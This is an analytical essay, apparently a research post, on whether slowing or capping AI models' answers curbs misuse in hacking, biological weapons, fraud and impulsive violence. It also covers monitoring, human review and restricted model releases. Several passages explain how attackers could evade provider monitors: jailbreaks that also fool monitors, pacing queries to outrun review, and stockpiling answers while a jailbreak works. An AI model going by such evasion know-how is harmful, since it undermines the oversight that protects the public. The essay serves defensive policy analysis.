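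Some malicious programs already query a model while they run, including two that Kutscher says do so to evade detection, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. A program that had to wait hours for an answer would lose most of the benefit, unless its maker switched to an open-weight model. Another program, QUIETVAULT, looks for AI tools the victim has installed and uses them to search for files. A provider that slowed only suspicious customers might not slow QUIETVAULT, since its requests would come from the victim's own software.

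### Break-ins that need no new flaw

Most hackers have simpler ways to break in than using AI to find flaws. TrustedSec, a company that tests other firms' security, accepts in *Mythos memory loss and the part infosec keeps missing* that Mythos is good at finding flaws and helping to write exploits. But it argues that most organisations' bigger problems are still stolen passwords, deceptive emails, old equipment and well-known flaws. Kutscher likewise attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and organisational failures, and does not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches.

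Exploits are still the most common way to break in. They began 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. Phone calls that trick an employee accounted for 11%, an earlier break-in by someone else for 10%, stolen passwords for 9% and deceptive emails for 6%. Verizon's figure for exploits is almost the same, at 31% of breaches. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), exploits overtook stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19 years.

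So even if a delay made every AI-written exploit useless, it would not affect about two thirds of these break-ins. A hacker with a stolen password doesn't need an exploit, and the password works until its owner changes it.

These figures describe 2025, before Mythos Preview and its successors, and the share of exploits may well have grown since. No obvious disaster occurred in the first weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but that is weak evidence that the share hasn't grown. Wiblin lists other possible explanations for the lack of a disaster: the safeguards may be working, criminals may be slow to change their habits, or the victims may not have noticed yet.

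Even when hackers use an exploit, it doesn't have to be recent. About 9% of the cases in the Qualys data, or 47 million, had no prospect of being fixed soon. An exploit for one of those could still work if it arrived months late.

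## Biological weapons, fraud and impulsive violence under delay

Almost every step of a hacking project happens on a computer, so a model can do most of the work, and waiting for the model can take up most of the project's time. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to get supplies and do laboratory work by hand, which takes weeks or months however fast a model answers. A fraudster on a phone call has only seconds to respond to the victim. A person who wants to hurt someone in a moment of rage may no longer want to by the time the answer arrives.

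### Biological weapons

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera argues that AI can speed up research and planning, but that most of the difficult steps are physical and require equipment, materials and practice. The steps also have to succeed in sequence, so if there are seven and each has a 50% chance of working, the whole project has less than a 1% chance. A person who keeps trying will therefore spend much of their time repeating failed steps.

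Suppose each attempt at one such step takes three weeks, and he succeeds on the sixth. After each of the five failures, he needs three rounds of questions to work out what went wrong. If every answer takes a day, he spends 15 days waiting, and the step takes 141 days instead of 126. If he also has to wait a week for new supplies after each failure, the answers arrive first and add no further delay.

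A strict daily cap could still hinder him if he needs the hundreds of queries that Greenblatt assumed, but a delay of a few days on otherwise unlimited answers probably would not.

### What the laboratory trials found

These numbers are invented, but two recent trials show how novices use AI in a real laboratory. The smaller one, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory work on a routine procedure with harmless materials. Five could use only the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. Three of the five with ChatGPT finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, four with ChatGPT and three without had finished.

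With groups this small, one lucky participant changes the success rate by 20 percentage points. The staff also helped people who got stuck. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the size of the uplift, but its timetable helps show what effect a delay would have. The procedure took about three days, and each of the first two generally ended with an overnight wait. Anyone who asked a question in the evening would have lost no time if the answer had taken until morning. Some participants complained that reading ChatGPT's long answers slowed down the work.

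In the larger trial, by Hong and colleagues, few people completed the three core tasks, and the proportion was about the same with and without AI. The trial comprised 39 four-hour laboratory sessions, or 156 hours. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran it, reports in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the AI group succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have more than doubled people's chances or reduced them by about a quarter.

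This result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The respondents predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%.

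Participants with AI sent 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes, which suggests that they could not have waited a day for each answer. If every prompt had depended on the previous answer and every answer had taken a day, their eight weeks of questions would have taken about two and a half years.

But many of these prompts probably made little difference. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. In one task, people with AI requested their first materials sooner than the internet group but requested the right ones at a similar rate, so the quick advice gave them a head start that did not lead to success. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Wrong answers set these participants back more than delayed answers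 would have.

Participants in the trial could use their AI models only during sessions, so a question that came up at the end of one had to wait 20 hours, or a whole weekend. A service that took 20 hours to answer would still have allowed them one round of questions per session, almost 40 in all. Instant answers also help little when someone can't continue until a test result comes back. In one task, participants sent samples away for testing and got the results within 24 hours.

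Hong and colleagues also left out some of the slowest parts of a real project by providing a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials. An attacker would have to arrange both, and even with slowed access to a model, he could get a lot of planning advice in that time.

### Better advice matters more than faster advice

AI made a much larger difference for the novices Zhang and colleagues studied, who worked at a computer rather than in a laboratory. Those with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better still when they worked alone, so the novices were not getting the best out of them. A person who asked for a complete answer and followed it might have done better than one who spent hours in conversation, and would have needed far fewer queries.

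One explanation for the gap between the two kinds of trial is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire only through practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that this was only part of the reason. They reread the conversations and laboratory notebooks from Hong and colleagues' trial. For one task, the original analysis counted 56 AI users as having chosen the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the practical work. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan in their last attempt, so the success rate among those with a workable plan was 41% (12 of 29).

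Some of the others might have failed even with the right plan. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly written questions better. If each attempt takes three weeks, a model that saves someone three failed attempts saves him nine weeks, far more than he would lose by waiting three days for its answer.

Waiting can even help someone with a long project, such as one that lasts a year, because he can put his later questions to better models than the one he started with. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to METR (2026), a post by another of the trial's authors for a research group that evaluates AI models.

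Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, think people rely too much on the difficulty of laboratory work to prevent misuse. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. Olvera is much more confident that practical difficulties will stop novices. If Jia and colleagues are right, a novice needs fewer attempts and his project is shorter, so a given delay takes up a larger share of it. But he still has to do the physical work, and waiting a few days for advice would rarely stop him from finishing.

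### Experiments that cannot wait

Delay has a much larger effect when something goes wrong during an experiment. Living material keeps changing while a person waits for advice, so he may have only minutes or hours to get an answer before he loses the whole attempt.

Suppose that getting a model's help within minutes raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 30% to 40%. The average number of attempts needed then falls from 3.3 to 2.5, which saves two and a half weeks if each attempt takes three weeks. If the help is useful only within those minutes, a delay of an hour could eliminate that saving.

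Nobody seems to have measured how much of the AI help novices get is this urgent. According to Hindustan Times, an essential skill in virology is knowing why one experiment failed and how to fix the problem in the next. Most such troubleshooting happens between attempts and can wait. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the AI users never uploaded a photograph, although a picture is an obvious way to get quick advice about something that looks wrong. They may have missed an opportunity, as METR suggests, or they may have had few emergencies.

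Current AI agents can be too slow for emergencies even without a rate limit. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records behind 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, and asked them what the laboratory should do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both met about 41% of the grading criteria, but Astra took a median of 5 minutes per decision and Opus took 35. That difference is trivial before a week-long experiment, but could be decisive if an experiment is already failing. Asking a chatbot a simple question is faster, though the answer may be worse.

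### How much money fraudsters make with AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received more than a million complaints of online crime from the public in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). That year the centre counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives the total as 22,364 complaints and $893 million, about 4% of all losses. The average loss in these complaints was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

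Victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI, so the true share of fraud involving AI could be much higher than reported. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported that investment scams cost victims $8.6 billion, of which the FBI could attribute only $632 million to AI. iTnews takes this as a sign that most victims failed to recognise the technology, but perhaps most of the scams didn't use it.

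The Consumer Federation of America tried to correct for unreported crime and estimated that Americans lost $148.2 billion to all online crime and $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud, as summarised in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so the AI fraud figure looks like the result of a general correction for unreported crime and adds little evidence about AI in particular.

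The FBI's categories do not separate bulk messages from live conversations, although these respond to a delay in opposite ways.

### Bulk messages

A bulk fraudster's income depends on how many people he reaches. Suppose he sends a million messages a month, and one in 100,000 persuades someone to pay him $2,000. He makes $20,000 a month. If a model tailors each message to its recipient and this makes the messages five times as effective, he makes $100,000, but he needs a million queries.

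A three-day delay on every message barely affects the fraudster. His first payments arrive three days late, and after that he makes as much per month as before. But a cap of 1,000 queries a day limits him to 30,000 tailored messages a month. If he sends his standard text to everyone else, he makes $22,400 that month, and the cap removes 97% of what he gained from the model.

He can recover some of that by asking the model for 50 good templates and using ordinary software to fill in names and other details. The templates would use only 5% of one day's allowance. How much the cap hinders him therefore depends on how much better individually written messages work than good templates.

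Email fraud against companies often needs far less output. In these scams, which cost victims $3 billion in 2025, a criminal typically poses as a supplier or an executive and asks an employee to send a payment. A few convincing emails may be enough, and he can prepare them days ahead, so neither a delay nor a cap would hinder him much.

### Long conversations by text

Investment and romance scams often run for weeks while the fraudster gains the victim's trust by text message. Together they cost victims $9.5 billion in 2025, so the largest losses are in a kind of fraud that works even with fairly slow replies. A victim will not be suspicious if a new friend takes an hour to answer, since most people are busy during the day. Waiting a full day for every reply would be a problem, although the fraudster could write the urgent ones himself.

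A limit on throughput would affect him more. If he uses a model to talk to 200 people and sends each 30 messages a day, he needs 6,000 queries a day. A cap of 300 queries a day would let him keep up only ten of these conversations.

### Live impersonation

According to the FBI, fraudsters posing as technical support took $2.1 billion in 2025, and those posing as government officials took $797.9 million. Both groups often work by phone. Most of the callers were probably people, though the FBI's figures do not show how many were AI models.

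A model can conduct a fraudulent phone call with very little output. Someone who speaks for 15 minutes of a half-hour call says about 2,250 words, or 3,000 tokens, so a cap of a million output tokens a day would allow more than 300 such calls. But a one-minute pause before each sentence would make the call impossible, and even ten seconds would make many victims suspicious. Delay therefore prevents this kind of fraud almost completely, as long as the fraudster depends on a model that the provider controls.

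A fraudster can often avoid the delay. Puri estimated that consumer-grade hardware would be enough for nearly all the voice-cloning and other campaigns studied. A fraudster can also talk to the victim himself and use AI only for preparation. The FBI's examples of AI in fraud, as KTVU lists them, include fake profiles, cloned voices and identity documents. He can make the profiles, the documents and a recorded message in a cloned voice weeks in advance. A delay on the provider's service affects only the parts of the deception in which AI has to respond to the victim.

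### Impulsive violence and self-harm

Someone who asks for help in a moment of rage or despair may no longer want the answer when it arrives, unlike a user seeking help with the other harms. If the intention to act lasts six hours on average and is equally likely to pass at any time, 97% of such people would still intend to act after a ten-minute delay, but only about 2% would after a one-day delay. A planner whose intention lasts a year on average is more than 99% likely to still have it after three days.

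The best-known evidence that a wait can prevent violence comes from laws that make gun buyers wait before collecting their guns. In *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) used every change in American states' waiting-period laws since 1970 to compare changes in gun deaths between states that introduced a wait and states that had none. They estimated that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by about 17%. For suicides, MinnPost's *Study finds that waiting periods for gun purchases save lives* (2017) gives a reduction of up to 11%. MinnPost also reports that the existing laws prevent an estimated 750 gun homicides a year, and that laws in all the other states would prevent another 910.

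States that choose to introduce a wait may differ from those that don't, for example by also taking other measures against crime. Luca and colleagues therefore also studied the Brady Act, a federal law that temporarily imposed a wait in 1994 on states without one. Gun homicides in those states again fell by 17%, and gun suicides by about 6%, according to the news summary *Waiting periods reduce deaths from guns, study suggests* (2017).

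Two different comparisons gave nearly the same figure for homicide, which is reassuring, but neither was an experiment. The 1994 law also required background checks, making the effect of the wait harder to isolate. Gun homicides were falling nationwide at the time, so the result depends on assuming that the affected states would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest.

The 17% fall in gun homicides is also surprisingly large, because a waiting period can prevent only killings in which someone would have used a newly bought gun. If these made up a third of gun homicides, the wait would have had to prevent half of them. If they made up less than 17%, the wait could not have caused the whole fall.

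It is also unclear how the waits work. Pacific Standard's *New Evidence Shows Waiting Periods for Gun Purchases Can Save Lives* reports that most researchers think people's feelings change during the extra days, but that the opportunity for some crimes may also pass. Similarly, by the time a delayed AI answer arrives, the user may no longer be willing to act on it, or the chance to use it may have passed.

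This evidence applies to AI models only by analogy. A person without a gun can't get an equivalent weapon in a few seconds, but someone whose chatbot is slow can use a search engine. An impulsive attacker may not need any information at all, since a man who is furious with his neighbour already knows how to hurt him. A delay may therefore remove most of the uplift for impulsive attackers and still prevent few attacks, because the uplift was small to begin with.

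Gun buyers typically wait for days, whereas a chatbot user usually gets the first answer at once and reaches a limit only after many messages. Current limits therefore give an angry person no time to cool off before the first answer, which may be the only one he wants.

Delaying every answer could harm people at risk of hurting themselves, because any advice to call a crisis line or talk to a friend would also arrive late. A provider that can recognise dangerous answers can refuse to give them, rather than delay them, and offer support immediately. A pause may make more sense when a long conversation deepens someone's despair but no single message is harmful enough to refuse.

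There appears to be no direct evidence from chatbots. Researchers could hardly run an experiment that gave people in crisis dangerous answers at different speeds. But providers could check their records for users who reached a message limit while asking about violence or self-harm, and count how many repeated the request after the limit reset. If few did, that would suggest the intention often passes, although some of the others may have found an answer elsewhere or acted without one.

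The table compares these harms with two kinds of hacking. The entries are rough judgements, and a harm can fall between two rows.

| Harm | Output needed | How fast the output loses value | Does waiting lengthen the project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons: planning and advice between experiments | Perhaps hundreds of answers | Hardly at all | Rarely, because supplies and laboratory work take longer |
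| Biological weapons: help during an experiment | A few answers | Within minutes or hours | Yes, a late answer can cost a whole attempt |
| Bulk fraud with tailored messages | One answer per message, up to millions a month | Slowly | Hardly, but a cap on volume cuts the income |
| Investment and romance scams | Many short replies per victim | Within hours or a day | Little if replies take an hour, a lot if they take a day |
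| Live impersonation | A few thousand tokens per call | Within seconds | The deception fails |
| Impulsive violence and self-harm | One or a few answers, or none | As the intention passes, perhaps within hours | The person may give up |
| Hacking: an exploit for a known flaw | Up to a few million tokens | Over days or weeks, as people install the fix | Yes, if writing the exploit is the slowest step |
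| Hacking: a long automated attack | Tens of millions of tokens | Depends on the target | Yes, if the delay applies to every query |

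## What defenders can do with the time a delay gives them

The user in the opening example waits three days for his program, but the wait protects people only if the AI provider or a software maker acts in that time. How much a delay helps defenders therefore depends on how fast they can catch a malicious user, repair a broken safeguard or fix the software he would attack.

### Catching a user before he finishes

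Greenblatt assumed that getting help with a biological weapon would take at least hundreds of queries. He calculated how closely a provider would have to monitor a biology service to stop such a project. Suppose automated monitors rate every query, people read the most suspicious 0.1%, and a harmful query has only a 5% chance of being among those. If the user needs 100 answers, the chance that all 100 queries escape notice is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 0.6%, so the provider has a 99.4% chance of catching him before he finishes. It can then ban him and report him to the FBI.

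With the same monitors, the provider would have a 79% chance of catching someone who needs 30 answers and a 5% chance of catching someone who needs only one.

Greenblatt's calculation also treats each query as an independent chance to catch the user. But a user whose jailbreak works on the monitors as well as the model might escape every time. If one attacker in ten had such a jailbreak, the provider would catch about 89% of all attackers instead of 99.4%. Greenblatt hoped this would be rare, because users risk a ban each time they try a jailbreak. He also accepted that if 200 people tried, one might get lucky. He proposed that the provider shut down the biology service, or substantially improve its monitoring, whenever more than three FBI investigations were open.

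Some evidence from hacking suggests that a long task gives safeguards many chances to intervene. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lifts some restrictions for security professionals it has vetted. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. The safeguards for ordinary customers stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Those for the lowest level of vetted access intervened at some point in 46 attempts, and the other four succeeded. At the next level, the safeguards blocked nothing, and the model completed 34 attempts.

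If each of the 50 attempts had taken 100 queries, a 2.5% chance of a block at each query would have been enough to stop 46 of them. But these were tests of hacking skill, and a criminal who disguised his requests might trigger fewer blocks.

Such blocks are automatic and immediate, so they work equally well on a fast service. A delay matters when people have to review the queries. Greenblatt did not include the speed of review, but suppose it takes two days. A user who sends all 100 queries within an hour has his answers long before anyone reads the first query. If he can send only 20 a day, he needs five days, and by then reviewers have dealt with the 60 queries from his first three days.

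| Queries sent | Time to finish | Queries reviewed by then | Chance of catching him in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in an hour | 1 hour | 0 | 0% |
| 40 a day | 2.5 days | 20 | 64% |
| 20 a day | 5 days | 60 | 95% |
| 10 a day | 10 days | 80 | 98% |

In general, the number of queries that get through before review is the daily rate multiplied by the review time in days. A provider can reduce either one. A provider that reviews queries within an hour could allow 480 a day and catch as many attackers as one that takes two days and allows ten. Faster review costs the provider money, but a stricter limit slows down every honest customer.

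Even a user who gets caught keeps the answers he already has. The monitors flag one harmful query in 20 on average, so if he sends 20 a day, they would typically flag one by the end of the first day. The reviewers reach the flagged query two days later, when he has about 60 answers. He may be able to manage without the other 40, or get them through another account.

A rate limit can also make a malicious user harder to spot. A hundred questions about viruses in one hour might attract attention by their number alone, but 20 a day looks like a student's work.

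Providers don't always act quickly on what they find. In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Delaying a user by three days doesn't help if the provider takes a week to start investigating.

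### Holding an answer until someone has checked it

A provider can hold an answer until a person approves it, so that it isn't released before the review is finished. The user then gets a harmful answer only if the reviewer makes a mistake, however long he is willing to wait. The hold needs to last only as long as the review, so if someone reviews the answer within ten minutes, holding it for three days adds no protection.

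Having people review answers is difficult because there are so many. Suppose a service handles a million queries a day and each review takes five minutes. Reviewing the most suspicious 0.1% would take 83 hours of work a day, which about ten people could do. Reviewing everything would take more than 10,000 people.

If the provider holds only the most suspicious 0.1% of answers, and its monitors work as in Greenblatt's example, 95 of every 100 harmful answers go out immediately. The few it holds are enough to identify a user who needs many answers, but someone who needs only one will probably get it without delay.

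Greenblatt suggested keeping biology out of the main model's training data and offering a separate model to people who need it. The separate model would get far less traffic, and if it received 10,000 queries a day, about 100 reviewers could check every answer. A commenter on his post worried that just a handful of answers from a model better than human experts at designing toxic substances might do serious harm. One reply was that such a model would have a narrow enough purpose for a person to screen every request.

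Delaying only the suspicious answers can alert the user. If most answers take seconds and one takes a day, he can guess that someone is checking it. He might then abandon the account and try a different wording on a new one. Delaying every answer equally would give him no such warning, which is one of the better arguments for slowing everyone down. A provider can get part of the same benefit by falsely blaming the delay on something ordinary, such as heavy traffic, but it would then be misleading its honest customers too.

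Checking a customer once takes less work than checking every answer. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest level of its Cyber Verification Program within a few days, while reviews for the next level may take a few weeks. After approval, an honest security team can work without further delay.

### Repairing a broken safeguard

A provider can also use the time to fix a safeguard that has failed. Clymer and colleagues simulated such a failure with their uplift model, which combines attackers' persistence with their chances of success. In the simulation, attackers begin their projects at random times. On a chosen day, someone finds a universal jailbreak, and the safeguards stop working altogether. Each attacker keeps the progress made so far and from then on advances as fast as with an unprotected assistant.

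In the example, the expected damage per year, averaged over many runs, rises after the jailbreak appears, crosses the developer's limit after three months, and eventually levels off. The developer has promised to respond within one month, so it has two months to spare. If it cannot repair the safeguards, it can restrict access to the model.

The developer has those three months because, even after a jailbreak gets attackers answers, they must still carry out a long project before they can do any harm. A slower service would lengthen that project and give the developer more time, although Clymer and colleagues did not simulate a slower service.

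They chose the settings as an illustration and call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The one-month response time is also arbitrary, and it has to include the time the developer takes to notice the jailbreak. They therefore want the developer to keep paying people to attack its safeguards after release, and to watch social media and black markets for jailbreaks. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak attracts no new attackers, which seems optimistic if it spreads publicly.

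If a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days, a one-month response would come too late. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open question. Their result does not apply to much of the fraud and hacking in the earlier examples, because those crimes take hours or days.

A patient attacker can also get around a fast repair by asking every question he expects to have while his jailbreak works and saving the answers for later. Clymer and colleagues partly overlook this in their safety case. Their fictional developer assumes that a novice can use at most three answers a day, so in the red-team tests it retrains its safeguards after every three successful answers or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. But a novice who can use only three answers a day may still want to collect 300 while he can and use them over time.

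A rate limit prevents him from building up such a store. The number of answers he gets from one jailbreak is at most

answers a day × days until the repair.

At three answers a day, he would have three answers if the repair took one day and 90 if it took 30 days. On Anthropic's lowest standard tier, he could collect all 300 within minutes, so even a same-day repair might come too late. This matters most for people who know what they will need, because people can't save answers to questions they haven't thought of yet.

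### Delaying an answer and delaying a release

When a provider delays a model's answer, the software's maker usually doesn't learn about the flaw. Suppose a model finds a zero-day (a flaw the maker doesn't know about) for a hacker, and the provider holds the result for three days. Nobody fixes the flaw in that time, because the only records of it are on the hacker's side and on the provider's computers. A provider that noticed the flaw could warn the maker, but three days would rarely be enough to fix it. According to Anthropic, serious flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average, and users then had to install the patches. Honest security researchers would also object if a provider reported their discoveries without asking.

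Delaying a model's release gives defenders much more opportunity to prepare than slowing its answers does. For weeks or months, selected organisations can use the model's new ability to find and fix their own flaws while criminals can't use it. The calculations about detection and jailbreaks apply to slower answers, because they depend on how quickly a user collects answers. The evidence below concerns delayed releases and withheld discoveries, so even if those helped defenders, that would not show that a three-day wait for each answer helps anyone patch software.

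### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. About 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, got access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic explained in a progress report from 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Schneier also suspected a practical reason, since Mythos was very expensive to run and Anthropic didn't seem to have the resources for a general release.

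On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Only a small fraction of defenders therefore got the head start directly, although many others use software that the partners maintain.

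Within about six weeks, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they considered serious. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

Fixing the flaws took longer, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects using Mythos Preview, which flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. By 22 May, people had checked 1,752 of these serious-rated flaws and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

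Anthropic pointed out that it had probably missed some patches and that many others were still on the way, because developers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before it is published. But it also described the low number as a real problem. Schneier (2026) was more critical in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complaining that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic would not release enough detail for others to check its data.

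Later figures are larger but hard to compare. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that by October, partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws and Anthropic's open-source scan had found 5,500 more. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reported that the partners' figures came from only 33 organisations. It also reported more than 9,300 patches.

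| Flaws | Number found | Known fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, fixed in April 2026 | 271 | 271 |
| Serious open-source flaws reported to maintainers by 22 May | 530 | 75 |
| Verified flaws from partners and the open-source scan, as announced in October | about 135,000 | more than 9,300 patches |
| All possible flaws on Anthropic's open-source list, 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |

The last row comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. Anthropic's list had gained nearly 12,000 entries since early September but only 15 fixes. The list is probably out of date, because VulnCheck counted 442 flaws in the public catalogue that it could credit to Anthropic. Many entries may not be real flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the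 34 reports about it and confirmed only six, all minor.

VulnCheck knew of attackers using only two of the 442 flaws. Defenders may have fixed the others in time, or criminals may never have wanted to use them.

Early access is most useful to defenders who can act on what they find. Firefox is the clearest success, because the organisation that found the flaws could also fix them and send updates to its users. Other companies had similar results with a model that wasn't restricted. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a tool for scanning a company's own code, customers used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

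### How long the head start lasted

By mid-May, about five weeks after the announcement, AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general sale, was comparable to Mythos Preview at hacking. Schneier also noted that the company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. On 22 May, Anthropic still knew of no patch for 455 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers.

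The lead may have been longer than five weeks. A newer version of Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on AISI's simulated networks. Wiblin guessed that GPT-5.5 was also worse at finding new flaws, since OpenAI had not announced comparable discoveries. He noted that nobody could yet tell whether Aisle's models would find the flaws that Anthropic was keeping secret. A criminal with a GPT-5.5 account would also have had to get past OpenAI's safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models at the level of Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

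Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people outside the programme, in a private online forum, had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model from what it knew of the company's past practices (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, 2026). They got in before the US cybersecurity agency CISA had access, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026).

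The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of access beyond one vendor's systems. David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also assumed that China already had the model, but offered no evidence. The case shows that a restricted release can fail on its first day without causing a known attack, though a more hostile group would probably have kept quiet about its access.

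Details of individual flaws also leak. In the autumn of 2026, the security firm Calif found serious flaws in PHP and Java, two widely used programming languages. News of each became public before the planned date, so the developers had to rush out their fixes, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

In the last part of the head start, defenders race to install a published fix before attackers exploit the flaw. Hackaday describes a Linux flaw, reported by a researcher at Anthropic, that could let an attacker take control of certain servers over the internet. The kernel's developers released a fix in mid-October, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, two major versions of Linux, still listed their systems as vulnerable. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers that accepted the type of connection involved and saw someone already scanning the internet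 for targets.

OpenAI has since used an unreleased model in the same way. In a ten-day search of the Linux kernel in October, the model produced 948 working exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine. During those ten days, other people patched more than 100 kernel flaws of the same general kind and publicly discussed about 300 more. Some of the work would therefore have happened without the head start, and other people may soon have found some of the same flaws.

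Developers have gradually moved from withholding a whole model to withholding its hacking abilities. When OpenAI announced in September that it would release its Astra model broadly, it at first limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In October, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program. Its public models now block most cybersecurity work, while vetted defenders can do more, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Restricting abilities this way can extend defenders' head start beyond a model's release, for as long as the safeguards hold and no rival offers the same abilities without them.

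Both companies expect that time to be short. In August they joined Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies in an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Several signatories sell the tools they urge defenders to use, but slow patching supports the warning.

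### Withheld findings in cryptography

A developer can also release a model but keep a particular discovery secret. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and did not publish their methods or the dates of the discoveries. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their models to stop them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

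Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper describes two attacks that Anthropic's researchers found with Mythos Preview, one on a proposed digital signature method and the other on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them did not expose one to criminals.

In December, defenders already knew to use the time to move to the US government's newer post-quantum standards. These rely on different mathematics, so the weaknesses do not affect them, and organisations had begun adopting them because of the threat from future quantum computers. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own move several years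 from now, but they are now aiming for the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

The companies see no immediate threat to the public. But the National Security Agency, which is responsible for protecting the most sensitive US networks, warned of a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

Secrecy helps only until someone else makes the same discovery. Two companies made it independently, and they acknowledge in their statement that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research too. If another group needs a year to make the discovery, an organisation that moves to the new standards by June 2027 will have protected its new messages in time. But if the weaknesses make old messages readable, the organisation can't protect those that an eavesdropper has already stored.

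## Which access controls change the outcome, and at what cost

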